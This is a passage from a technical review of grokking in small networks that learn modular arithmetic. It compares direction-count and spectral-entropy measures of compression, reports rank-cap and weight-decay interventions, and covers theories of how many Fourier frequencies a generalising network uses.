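The accuracy-based count, $d_{\text{acc}}$, is the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the test accuracy. The output-based count, $d_{\text{out}}$, is the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values. For networks trained with cross-entropy loss, the researchers first subtracted each input's average score from its scores, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the network's answer or its confidence.

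The accuracy-based count can fall just because the margin has grown. Suppose the correct answer scores 0.1 above the best wrong one, and deleting a direction reduces this margin by 0.2. The prediction becomes wrong, so the direction counts as needed. If more training raises the margin to 0.5 and the direction still contributes 0.2, deleting it leaves a margin of 0.3 and the prediction stays correct. The count has fallen by one, although the outputs depend on the direction as much as before.

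The output-based count also works on networks that only memorise. Their test accuracy is close to zero, so keeping 99% of it means little.

### What the two counts found

In the transformer, the output-based count of directions fell as the network grokked. Mehendale and Chopra followed four matrices, which each needed 27 to 53 directions three thousand steps before the onset of grokking, 11 to 17 at the onset, and 8 to 13 by the end of training. In the networks that never grokked, the counts also fell a little, but the matrices still needed 23 to 83 directions at the end.

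In the MLP trained with squared error, the accuracy-based count fell from 110 around the onset to 65 at step 20,000, while the median margin rose from 0.11 to 0.47. The output-based count stayed at 122 over the same period and was 127 by the end of training, higher than the 116 of an untrained network.

| Network | Count | Before or around the onset | After the onset | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
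| Transformer, per matrix | Output-based | 27–53 | 9–14 | 8–13 |
| MLP, squared error | Accuracy-based | 110 | 65 | 89 |
| MLP, squared error | Output-based | 122 | 122 | 127 |
| MLP, cross-entropy | Accuracy-based | 105 | 99 | 48 |
| MLP, cross-entropy | Output-based | 120 | 120 | 70 |

The accuracy-based count in the squared-error MLP later rose again, from 65 to 89, even though test accuracy stayed at 100%. This happened because the strongest directions kept growing. If t is the part of a neuron's input that comes from the 65 strongest directions and r the part from the rest, deleting the rest changes the neuron's activation by

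$$(t+r)^2-t^2=2tr+r^2$$

The change grows with t, even if r stays the same. With only its 65 strongest directions, the network kept 99% accuracy at step 20,000 but 58% at the end of training. A paper that reported this count at a single checkpoint could therefore have given 65 or 89 for the same network, depending on which one it used.

The directions that the accuracy-based count leaves out still affect the answers. Mehendale and Chopra added random noise to the MLP's hidden layer at the end of training. Accuracy fell to 92% when the noise was in the directions needed for accuracy, and to 71% when the same amount of noise was in the other directions.

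The steady output-based count in this MLP is good evidence that the fall in the accuracy-based count was misleading. But it is weak evidence about whether networks simplify when they grok, because the squared-error loss makes a fall in the output-based count very unlikely. A target with a single 1 and 96 zeros contains every frequency at equal strength. Leaving out one frequency changes the output by $\sqrt{2/97}$, or about 14%, which is over the 10% limit. A network that matches its targets closely therefore has to keep nearly all the frequencies.

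Cross-entropy has no such requirement. With this loss, the MLP's output-based count did fall, to 70 or 81 depending on the learning rate, but it was still about 120 just after the onset.

Mehendale and Chopra attribute the remaining gap between the MLP and the transformer to their architectures. The transformer's embedding has 90% of its Fourier power in about four frequencies. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine, so four frequencies need eight directions, which is close to the accuracy-based count in three of the four matrices. The direction count in this network therefore agrees with a count of the features. The MLP's first layer receives the two numbers separately, so each frequency takes up four directions, and the layer spreads its weights over most of the 48 frequencies.

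All of these networks learned to add modulo 97, but the final output-based count was 8 to 13 in the transformer, 70 to 81 in the cross-entropy MLP and 127 in the squared-error MLP. The task alone evidently does not determine how many directions a generalising solution uses.

### How closely the fall follows the onset

To study the timing, Mehendale and Chopra tracked the effective rank of the matrix that feeds the transformer's 512 neurons. From step 4,000, when the initial weights had almost completely decayed, to the end of training, the effective rank fell by about 60% in the transformers that grokked and by 15% to 23% in the seven that only memorised.

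The fall was steepest about 900 steps after the onset, whether a network grokked at step 6,500 or at step 21,000. The times of the onset and the steepest fall had a correlation of 0.99, so the fall tracks the onset and not memorisation, which was always over by step 250. The researchers defined the measure on 15 transformers and then trained 15 more, to guard against choosing a measure that happened to fit. The steepest fall came after the onset in 14 of the new runs and exactly at the onset in the other.

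The best evidence that generalisation matters comes from comparing networks at the same training step. At step 12,500, 20 of the 29 transformers had passed their onset and nine had not. The number of directions that held 99% of the matrix's squared singular values averaged 32 in the networks past their onset and 72 in the others. In the only run with the same settings that never grokked, it was 86. All of these networks had trained for the same time with the same weight decay, so neither can explain the difference.

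Weight decay may still have removed the directions, as part of the cleanup that Nanda and colleagues described. The timing fits this explanation. Mehendale and Chopra also tracked a loss that rises as the memorising solution disappears. This loss was halfway through its rise about 1,030 steps before the onset, close to when the output-based count had fallen halfway in three of the four matrices. The comparison at equal steps rules out weight decay acting alone, but decay could still have removed directions that generalisation had made redundant.

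In the squared-error MLP, effective rank began to fall an average of about 6,400 steps after the onset. The order was the same in all 45 runs across addition modulo 97, multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113. But the fall was only about 10%, and it depended on a detail of the optimiser.

### Forcing a network to use fewer directions

Low rank could cause generalisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that one way to understand grokking is that the network first memorises, and weight decay's pressure towards low rank then pushes it to generalise. If so, a network restricted to few directions from the start should grok sooner.

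Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so that W can never use more than r directions at any point in training. Splitting the matrix also affects training in other ways, so they compared each rank cap with a control that had the same split but full rank. In the squared-error MLP, the split alone moved the onset from about step 12,500 to step 1,700, while in the transformer it delayed the onset.

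The choice of comparison network reverses the conclusion for the MLP. With a cap of 32 directions, the MLP grokked at about step 4,100, which is a third of the steps the ordinary network needed but two and a half times as many as the control needed.

The transformer provides a fairer test, because its solution needs only about 13 directions in the matrix that feeds its neurons and eight in its embedding. Most of the caps left room for that solution:

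| Maximum number of directions | Neurons' input matrix: runs that grokked | Average onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap (split control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The averages include only the runs that grokked, so the early onset in the bottom row comes from a single network. The caps made grokking less reliable and did not clearly speed it up.

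With five runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The uncapped controls began to grok thousands of steps apart, and oddly, four runs grokked with the embedding capped at 24 but only one with the looser cap of 32. Some of the runs that failed to grok may also have just needed more time. The embedding's uncapped controls took 18,050 steps on average, which leaves little time for a slower network if these runs stopped at step 25,000 like the main ones.

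Another intervention penalised the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This pushes a network towards fewer directions, as an L1 penalty pushes it towards fewer nonzero weights. In the squared-error MLP, a penalty weight of $10^{-7}$ lowered the first layer's effective rank to 79 shortly before the usual onset, compared with 116 without the penalty. It also delayed the onset from step 12,700 to step 16,200. A penalty a third as strong had almost no effect on the onset, and one three times as strong stopped the network from learning. The delay may therefore come from the penalty interfering with learning in general.

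Weight decay had an unexpected effect in the same MLP:

| Weight decay | Average onset | Fall in effective rank after the onset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,700 | 14.9% |
| 0.001 | 12,700 | 14.4% |
| 0.01 (main runs) | 12,700 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 12,800 | 2.2% |
| 0.1 | 13,400 | 0.5% |

The network grokked at almost the same time with and without weight decay, and stronger decay made the fall in effective rank smaller. Effective rank fell because the strongest directions grew, and weight decay limited that growth. This contradicts the usual explanation that weight decay lowers the rank by removing weak directions.

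Mehendale and Chopra traced the growth to ε, a small constant in the AdamW optimiser. AdamW divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, and adds ε to the estimate to avoid dividing by zero. Late in training, the gradients became so small that ε was larger than the estimate. AdamW then behaved like ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 (0.001 divided by $10^{-8}$). When they raised ε from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ at step 20,000, the effective rank ended at 118 instead of 105, and test accuracy stayed at 100%.

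The cross-entropy MLP also kept more directions under stronger weight decay. When the decay was raised from 0.01 to 0.1, it began to grok at step 2,300 instead of step 10,100, but its output-based count at the end was 118 directions instead of 70.

Effective rank can also fall without weight decay, as it did in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* when a network trained on 90% of the data generalised. With so much training data, though, the delay before generalising may have been short, so the fall may have more to do with learning a rule than with grokking.

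From the timing and the interventions, Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. Their results are good evidence that low rank by itself does not make a network generalise. But capping the rank from the first step is a different intervention from compressing the network late in training. A network may need spare directions while it learns the rule and still benefit from losing them afterwards. Testing this would require preventing the compression, or imposing it part-way through the transition.

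### Does compression come before generalisation?

In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (April 2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues did try to prevent the number of directions from falling, and reached a different conclusion. They report that the fall comes before generalisation and helps to cause it. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 with the same learning rate and weight decay as Mehendale and Chopra, but on 20% of the pairs.

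They measured activations, not weights. Every 200 steps, they recorded the activations just before the last layer on 512 fixed inputs and worked out the share of the variance, $p_k$, along each of the d = 128 directions. The normalised spectral entropy is

$$\tilde H=\frac{-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln d}$$

The entropy $\tilde H$ is 1 if the activations vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. An entropy of $\tilde H$ corresponds to $128^{\tilde H}$ effective directions. On average, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%. This is a drop from about 44 effective directions to about 19.

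The entropy started to drop quickly before that point in all ten runs, on average 1,020 steps earlier. When accuracy reached 99%, the entropy averaged 0.609 and ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs. Truong and colleagues describe 0.609 as a critical threshold that every network crosses before it generalises, but this cannot be right, because the run at 0.654 had reached 99% accuracy without crossing it.

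The two studies disagree less about timing than their conclusions suggest, because they date the fall in different ways. Truong and colleagues give the step at which a rapid fall was first detectable, while the 900 steps in Mehendale and Chopra refer to the steepest point. The transformers in the October study also began to compress before their onset:

| Event | Average timing | Test accuracy at the time |
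|---|---|---|
| Start of the fall in effective rank (transformer) | 1,888 steps before 95% accuracy | About 34% |
| Rapid fall in spectral entropy detected (transformer) | 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy | Not stated |
| Output-based count half-way down (three of four matrices) | 740–960 steps before 95% accuracy | About 60% |
| Steepest fall in effective rank (transformer) | 905 steps after 95% accuracy | Close to 100% |
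| Start of the fall in effective rank (squared-error MLP) | 6,367 steps after 95% accuracy | 100% |

A fall counted as rapid if it exceeded 0.05 over five measurements, which span about 1,000 steps. The fall may therefore have begun up to 2,000 steps before the networks reached 99% accuracy. That is close to the start that Mehendale and Chopra found with a different measure.

The more important question is whether compression starts before test accuracy begins to rise. In the October study, compression started after test accuracy had passed 10% in 28 of the 29 transformers that grokked. Truong and colleagues do not compare the timing of the rapid fall with the start of the rise in accuracy. If accuracy rose about as gradually as in the October runs, their networks were already getting more than half of the test pairs right when the rapid fall became detectable.

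The results do differ in the long plateau before that. Truong and colleagues report that the entropy declined steadily from about step 200, while test accuracy was still at chance. The decay of the initial weights, which lowers effective rank early in training, could also explain the early part of this decline, because the weights shrank at the same rate in both studies.

The decay of the initial weights cannot explain the rapid fall, which came at about step 13,340 on average, when only about two millionths of each initial weight was left. The test for a rapid fall also consistently picked out a time about 1,000 steps before generalisation, so it was not detecting the early decay. The decay is a more plausible explanation in another experiment from the same study, in which transformers learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Those networks generalised after 4,380 steps on average,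 when more than 1% of each initial weight remained, and the test detected a rapid fall beforehand in only five of ten runs.

The rest of the slow decline may reflect the generalising solution forming while the network still gives memorised answers. In five further runs, Truong and colleagues measured how closely the ten strongest directions matched waves over the correct answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match rose from about 0.25 after memorisation to 0.62 when the networks grokked. The match and the entropy had a correlation of −0.82, but a strong correlation would be expected anyway because both changed steadily during training. Still, the rising match shows that this wave structure was developing during the plateau.

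They also use the entropy to forecast when a network will grok. The entropy's distance from 0.609 accounts for about half of the variation in the remaining training time. They compare this forecast with ones based on the size of the weights and on training accuracy, but not with one based on the number of steps already taken, which would also help predict the time left.

### Preventing the fall in entropy

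To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues mixed each training example's activations with 10% of another example's, and trained the network to give the right answer from both the original and the mixed activations. This kept the activations more spread out and delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also made the size of the weights follow its normal course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, and 28 of 30 networks grokked. They conclude that the fall in entropy, rather than growth of the weights, is the main driver of generalisation in these networks.

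This is weaker evidence than the size of the delay suggests. Mixing adds interference from an unrelated example, which could slow learning regardless of its effect on the number of directions. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects may contribute to the delay. They also report that mixing kept the entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten networks in the basic experiment still grokked. If both statements are correct, a network does not need to cross the threshold to generalise.

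The results of the rank caps and the mixing experiment are compatible. Forcing a transformer to use few directions from the start did not help it grok, and keeping its activations spread out slowed grokking. Both results would follow if compression helps complete the change but cannot start it. They would also follow if both interventions made training harder.

A network can use few directions and still fail to generalise. On addition modulo 41, Truong and colleagues trained an MLP that memorised its examples within 500 steps. Its entropy then fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the value at which their transformers generalised, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. Its strongest directions did not match the waves over the answers, so the network had compressed without learning the rule.

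This result also qualifies the finding that memorising networks compress less. In the October study, the effective rank of MLPs trained on random labels fell by only about 1%, compared with about 10% in those that grokked. Those figures are for weights, whereas entropy is calculated from activations and depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance. A few high-variance directions can lower the entropy even if the network still depends on many low-variance ones.

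### Directions of change, and a task with the opposite pattern

Other studies count the directions in which the weights move from step to step. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) tracked the gap between the second and third strongest of these directions. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked. It shrank by a similar factor in only one of 24 controls. Six of the controls had the same weight decay as the runs that grokked but learned other operations.

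The measure therefore separates the two groups well, but it is weak evidence about the number of features. Xu interprets the shrinking gap as the updates concentrating on fewer directions. However, the gap is an absolute difference, so it also shrinks when all the updates become smaller. If it shrank relative to the size of the updates, the second and third directions would be getting closer in strength, which does not clearly show that the updates are concentrating on two directions.

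Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, then asked what moves the weights along the strongest of these directions. The main task was to track how deeply nested each position is in a string of brackets. Before the networks grokked, the training data accounted for about 98% of the movement. At grokking, its share dropped to 5%, and weight decay accounted for the rest. Xu also continued training a network that had already grokked, with and without weight decay. The overall size of its weights ended at about 40 without decay and 15 with it. Test accuracy was still 97% without decay, so the network kept the rule even though decay was no longer compressing its weights.

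By one measure, the network that generalised in the bracket task used more directions to represent nesting depth than the one that memorised. Xu averaged the activations at each depth and measured how much of the variation between these averages lay along each direction. The strongest direction accounted for 81% of the variation in a network that had only memorised and 34% in one that had grokked. The memorising networks had trained without weight decay, so the difference may be due to weight decay rather than generalisation. The averages also capture only variation related to depth.

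## What theory predicts about the number of features

Some theories of grokking predict that a generalising network will use more features than a memorising one, which is consistent with the extra directions in Xu's bracket task, while others predict fewer. Most of these theories are about the size of a network's weights, so deriving a number of features from them requires further assumptions. The predictions differ largely because those assumptions differ.

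### Why a rule can be cheaper than a lookup table

The usual argument for fewer features is based on how much weight each solution needs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favours the more efficient solution, meaning the one that produces a given output with the smallest weight norm. A memorising network must store more for each new training example, so its norm should grow with the training set, whereas a rule that already gets the new example right doesn't have to change. Kaarel and Dmitry, in *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, explain that a rule uses the same weights to raise the correct score on many examples, while a memorising network uses separate weights for each.

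Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained on random labels to get networks that only memorised, and on large datasets to get networks that only used the rule. For the second group, they checked that over 95% of the size of the outputs came from waves. To produce a score of a given size for the correct answer, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm the more examples they had to store, while the generalising networks needed the same norm whatever the size of the dataset.

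With few enough examples, memorising should therefore be more efficient than learning the rule. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by taking networks that had learned the rule from all the pairs and training them further on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. The subset size at which accuracy fell hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, but it did depend on the starting weights. The networks that had already learned the rule still had a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that level.

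Efficiency in this sense is weight norm per unit of output, which doesn't directly determine the number of features. A solution with many small parts can have a lower norm than one with a few large parts.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, come closer to counting features. They trained a toy network to compress 10,000 rarely active features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. With a small training set, the network placed one training example at each corner of a regular polygon. With a large training set, it placed five of the real features at the corners of a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. A memorising network therefore has one feature per training example, so the generalising network's five features are fewer than those of a network that has memorised 100 examples, but more than those of one that has memorised three.

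This experiment compares separate networks trained on datasets of different sizes, so it doesn't show what happens inside one network as it groks. A follow-up by Adam Jermyn, published with the paper, shows that one network can have both kinds of feature. When one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000, the network still had five features, but one corner of the pentagon represented the memorised example and the other four represented real features.

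### One frequency or twenty-six

Modular addition provides an argument for using more features. Suppose a network adds modulo 53 and gives frequency k an amplitude $\alpha_k\ge 0$. There are 26 frequencies to choose from, because k and 53 − k produce the same cosine. The margin of the right answer over one that is off by d is

$$m(d)=\sum_{k=1}^{26}\alpha_k\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi k d}{53}\right)$$

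Let the amplitudes add up to 1. If the network uses a single frequency k, some wrong answer has kd one away from a multiple of 53, and the margin over that answer is only $1-\cos(2\pi/53)\approx 0.007$. If all 26 frequencies have equal amplitudes, the cosines for any wrong answer add up to −1/2, so the margin over every wrong answer is $1+1/52\approx 1.02$.

Dividing the amplitude equally across all the frequencies gives the largest possible smallest margin. Averaged over the 26 possible distances d, the margin is 53/52 whatever the shares are. The smallest margin cannot exceed this average, and only equal shares make all the margins the same. A few well-chosen frequencies still achieve a good part of this margin. Frequencies 1 and 8 in equal shares have a smallest margin of 0.19, and frequencies 1, 8, 12, 14 and 18 have one of 0.64.

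One frequency is enough for correct answers, but cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Reaching a margin of 1 would require an amplitude of 142 with a single frequency, compared with a total amplitude of 0.98 with all 26 frequencies.

### How the smallest weights can be spread out

Weight decay can also favour using more parts. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model, $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model first reaches weights of about (0, 2), which fit the example but fail on other sums. Weight decay then moves it to about (1, 1), which adds any two numbers. The sum of the squared weights falls from 4 to 2, while the number of weights in use rises from one to two.

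Musat proves a more general version. Once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay moves its weights approximately in the direction that lowers the weight norm fastest without raising the training error. The proof assumes squared error, a smooth network, and a vanishingly small learning rate and weight decay.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, applies the idea to frequencies. He assumes that the squared weight norm is roughly the sum of the squared amplitudes and asks how a network can reach a margin δ at the lowest cost:

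$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \sum_k\alpha_k^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k\alpha_k\psi_k\ge\delta,\qquad \psi_k=1-\cos\frac{2\pi k}{p}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\left(\sum_k\alpha_k\psi_k\right)^2\le\sum_k\alpha_k^2\,\sum_k\psi_k^2$, with equality only when the amplitudes $\alpha_k$ are proportional to the $\psi_k$. Since every $\psi_k$ is positive, the solution with the smallest $\sum_k\alpha_k^2$ for a given nonzero $\sum_k\alpha_k\psi_k$ uses every frequency.

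The constraint in this derivation covers only wrong answers that are off by one. Modulo 53, the resulting solution gives frequency 26 about 285 times the amplitude of frequency 1, and its margin over every other wrong answer is only two thirds of δ. If we require a margin of δ over every wrong answer, the optimal solution gives all frequencies the same amplitude, so correcting the derivation strengthens its conclusion.

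The assumption about cost matters more. It requires each frequency to have its own set of weights, nearly perpendicular to the others. Schiffman notes that overlap between these sets reduces the benefit of spreading. The assumption also requires a frequency's amplitude to grow in proportion to its weights, which is doubtful in a network with several layers.

### Depth changes the price of a frequency

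Suppose the signal for one frequency passes through κ layers and has a weight of size x in each. Its amplitude is $\alpha=x^\kappa$, and its squared weights add up to

$$\kappa x^2=\kappa\,\alpha^{2/\kappa}$$

Doubling the amplitude of a frequency quadruples the penalty in a network with one layer, doubles it with two, and raises it by 59% with three. Adding layers therefore makes strengthening a frequency the network already uses more favourable relative to starting a new one.

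Varma and colleagues use the same relationship in a simple model where several solutions produce the same scores on the training data. They prove that weight decay gives every solution some weight if κ is below 2, and gives all the weight to the most efficient solution if κ is 2 or more and no other solution is equally efficient. In one of their simulations, κ is 1.2 and the memorising solution has twice the norm of the rule, so by their theorem it should keep an eighth as much weight as the rule. A plain count of features would then still include the memorised ones after the network had learned the rule.

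The theory doesn't predict which case applies to real networks. Of 200 transformers trained on dataset sizes where the two solutions are about equally efficient, at least six ended with middling test accuracy. This suggests that both solutions can coexist, although some of these runs might have changed with more training.

Unlike the solutions in this model, each frequency separates the correct answer from a different set of wrong answers. The table shows the squared weight norm that a network needs for a margin of 1, calculated from the norm formula and the margins for addition modulo 53. The values leave out the constant factor κ, so they are comparable only within a column.

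| Frequencies in equal shares | Smallest margin at total amplitude 1 | Cost, κ = 1 | Cost, κ = 2 | Cost, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 20,300 | 142 | 27.3 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.19 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 1, 8, 12, 14 and 18 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| All 26 | 1.02 | 0.037 | 0.98 | 2.9 |

Using all 26 frequencies gives the smallest penalty when κ is 1 or 2, but when κ is 3, using five gives a smaller penalty. As κ grows further, $\alpha^{2/\kappa}$ approaches 1 for each frequency in use, so the penalty approaches the number of frequencies. This calculation is rough because it ignores that a frequency needs several neurons and that frequencies can share weights. Still, it shows that the same weight decay can favour many features in one network and few in another.

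The case of κ = 2 also explains how ordinary weight decay can remove directions entirely. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied networks that multiply two weight matrices, A and B, as transformer attention layers do. They proved that a penalty on the squared weights of A and B has the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, up to a limit on its rank. In a simple linear example, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount λ from each singular value and sets those smaller than λ to zero. If the singular values that best fit the data are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and λ is 0.4, the first two become zero and the others become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a single matrix instead of a product, weight decay would divide all five by 1.4 and remove none.

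But a preference for low rank need not mean a preference for few frequencies. The nuclear norm grows in proportion to amplitude, and using all 26 frequencies equally still reaches a given margin with the smallest norm. The penalty removes a direction only if that direction reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty.

Depth might partly explain why the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only five frequencies, since a transformer has more layers of weights than a two-layer network. But depth cannot be the whole explanation, because Schiffman's transformers gained frequencies when weight decay continued after grokking.

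### Every frequency, but one per neuron

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) have the most complete result on modular addition, in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. They studied networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. They proved that if such a network has the largest possible margin for a given total size of weights, each neuron in use has a single frequency, and every frequency has at least one neuron.

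A neuron's average contribution to the margin is largest when it uses one frequency, because the contribution depends on the product of the strengths of its weights on a, on b and on the output at the same frequency. If the neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to $1/\sqrt2$ of its former value and each product to about 0.35. The two products add up to 0.71, so the neuron contributes 29% less with weights of the same overall size.

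The result that the network uses every frequency depends more on the assumptions. The theorem requires training on all possible pairs and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 208 for addition modulo 53. It also uses an unusual measure of weight size, the sum of the cubes of the neurons' weight norms. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies both its output and the cube of its norm by eight, so this measure grows in proportion to amplitude, as in the κ = 2 column. Ordinary weight decay on the same network corresponds to κ = 3, which the theorem does not cover.

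In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, ordinary weight decay does penalise a neuron in proportion to the size of its output, because doubling the neuron's weights quadruples both the penalty and the output. The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks, but Morwani and colleagues trained one on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary penalty on the squared weights. Its neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies, and a typical neuron had about 90% of its Fourier power in a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports the same pattern for addition modulo 23, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports it for a generalised form of modular addition.

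These results all concern networks trained on every pair, so they don't directly describe a network that starts by memorising. The theorem also describes the best possible network as the penalty approaches zero, and training may settle on a different one. The rule that the best network uses every frequency doesn't carry over to every task. Morwani and colleagues also studied group composition, which includes combining two rearrangements of the same items. There, mathematical objects called irreducible representations take the place of frequencies, and for some groups the best network uses only a subset of them.

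For sparse parity, they proved that when the margin is as large as possible, each neuron in use responds only to the relevant entries and gives them weights of equal size. This doesn't limit the number of neurons. Four are enough for three relevant entries, the same number as in the smallest known ReLU solution, but a network can split a neuron into two smaller copies with the same combined output without reducing the margin.

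### Competition between frequencies

How a network learns also affects which frequencies remain. He et al. proved that when the starting weights are small, frequencies compete inside each neuron. All of them grow at first, but one with a larger starting strength and better-aligned waves grows exponentially faster and takes over. They compare this to a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins.

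This explains why each neuron ends up with one frequency, but not why a whole network would have only a few. Suppose 512 neurons were each assigned one of the 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113 at random. Every frequency would have at least one neuron in more than 99% of such networks. The 512-neuron transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used only five frequencies.

The shared embedding is a likely reason. Every neuron in that transformer receives the two numbers through the same embedding, so if a frequency disappears there, no neuron can use it. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) studied how frequencies compete in the embedding and found that those with stronger initial signals and gradients were more likely to survive. Kaarel and Dmitry describe a network that learned five frequencies although its embedding had room for 12, so lack of space doesn't explain the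 losses. They suggest that regularisation limits how many frequencies a network can learn fully, and that a partly learned frequency is much less useful than a complete one.

Weight decay can also eliminate whole neurons. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold for this in two-layer networks with small starting weights. A neuron shrinks towards zero unless its strongest frequency grows fast enough to outpace the decay. In their experiments, which included 10% wrong labels, most neurons shrank and a few grew, each dominated by one frequency. A frequency disappears only when all its neurons do, so the number of neurons in use can fall a long way before any frequency is lost.

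Other results suggest that the number of frequencies can rise during learning. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a two-layer network learned addition modulo 20 from inputs made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. It learned the waves one at a time, strongest first. The number of frequencies a network ends up with can also depend on how it learns. For addition modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that networks needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to keep 95% of their test accuracy after ordinary training with Adam, and 9.3 after training with another learning rule.

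Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, argues that pressure to learn more features builds up late in training. He divides grokking in a two-layer network into three stages. In the first, the output layer fits the training data using the random features in the hidden layer, which makes the network look as if it has memorised. In the second, each hidden neuron learns independently by climbing a function that measures how well its activation predicts the labels. For addition with an odd modulus, each peak of this function is a single frequency and all the peaks are equally high, so the neuron's starting point decides which frequency it learns.

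In the third stage, neurons begin to affect each other. Those with similar activations push each other apart, and the training signal shifts towards features the network still lacks. Tian proves this for squared error. With cross-entropy loss, the training signal fades as the margin grows, so the pressure to add the missing frequencies may be weaker.

### What "intrinsically sparser" can mean

The theories agree best on individual neurons. Both the margin argument and the competition argument lead to neurons with a single frequency, so the generalising solution to modular addition is sparse in that sense. For the network as a whole, the prediction depends on the assumptions:

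| Argument | What it favours | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | A rule over a lookup table | Enough training examples; for a claim about counts, also that a lower norm means fewer features |
| Minimum squared norm | All frequencies | Amplitude proportional to weights; little overlap between frequencies |
| Largest margin | One frequency per neuron, all frequencies in total | One wide hidden layer; all pairs in training; a cost proportional to amplitude |
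| Weight decay on a product of matrices | Fewer directions | Some directions reduce the error too little to repay their cost |
| Competition within neurons | One frequency per neuron | Small random starting weights |
| Tian's third stage | Frequencies the network lacks | Two layers; squared error |

None of these arguments shows that generalising by itself requires only a few features. A network that implements the rule can still need far fewer than one that implements a lookup table. Morwani and colleagues construct a lookup table in the same kind of network, using two neurons for each input pair. Covering all 2,809 pairs modulo 53 takes 5,618 neurons, and each neuron's weights contain every frequency at equal strength. For the rule, 208 neurons with one frequency each are enough.

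The wave solution uses 27 times fewer neurons in total than the lookup table, but about as many are active on each input. In the lookup table, 209 neurons respond to an input, because a neuron can respond whenever its pair shares a number with the input in the same position. In the wave solution, nearly all of the 208 neurons respond to every input. A trained network might memorise more compactly than this lookup table, which would make the difference in total neurons smaller.

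## Experiments that change the training penalty or the route to the solution

If the generalising solution is compact in itself, a network should find a compact solution with any training penalty, or with none. If the penalty causes the compactness, the number of features should change with the penalty, even when test accuracy stays the same. Researchers have tried several penalties and starting points, but they measured the delay before generalisation more often than the number of features.

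### Grokking without weight decay

Many networks that grok with weight decay never generalise without it. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to rounding errors.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss just by making all its scores larger. For addition modulo 113, if the correct answer has a margin m over each of the 112 wrong ones, the loss is

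$$\ln\left(1+112\,e^{-m}\right)$$

Doubling every score doubles the margin m and lowers the loss without changing any answers. After memorisation, the training updates increasingly pointed in the direction that scales up the scores. Eventually the margin is so large that the computer rounds the loss to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1, and the loss reaches this limit at a margin of roughly 16 to 21, depending on the order in which the computer adds the terms. The training signal from the correct answers then disappears and learning stops, sometimes before there is any improvement in test accuracy.

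Prieto and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential function in the loss with one that grows much more slowly:

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

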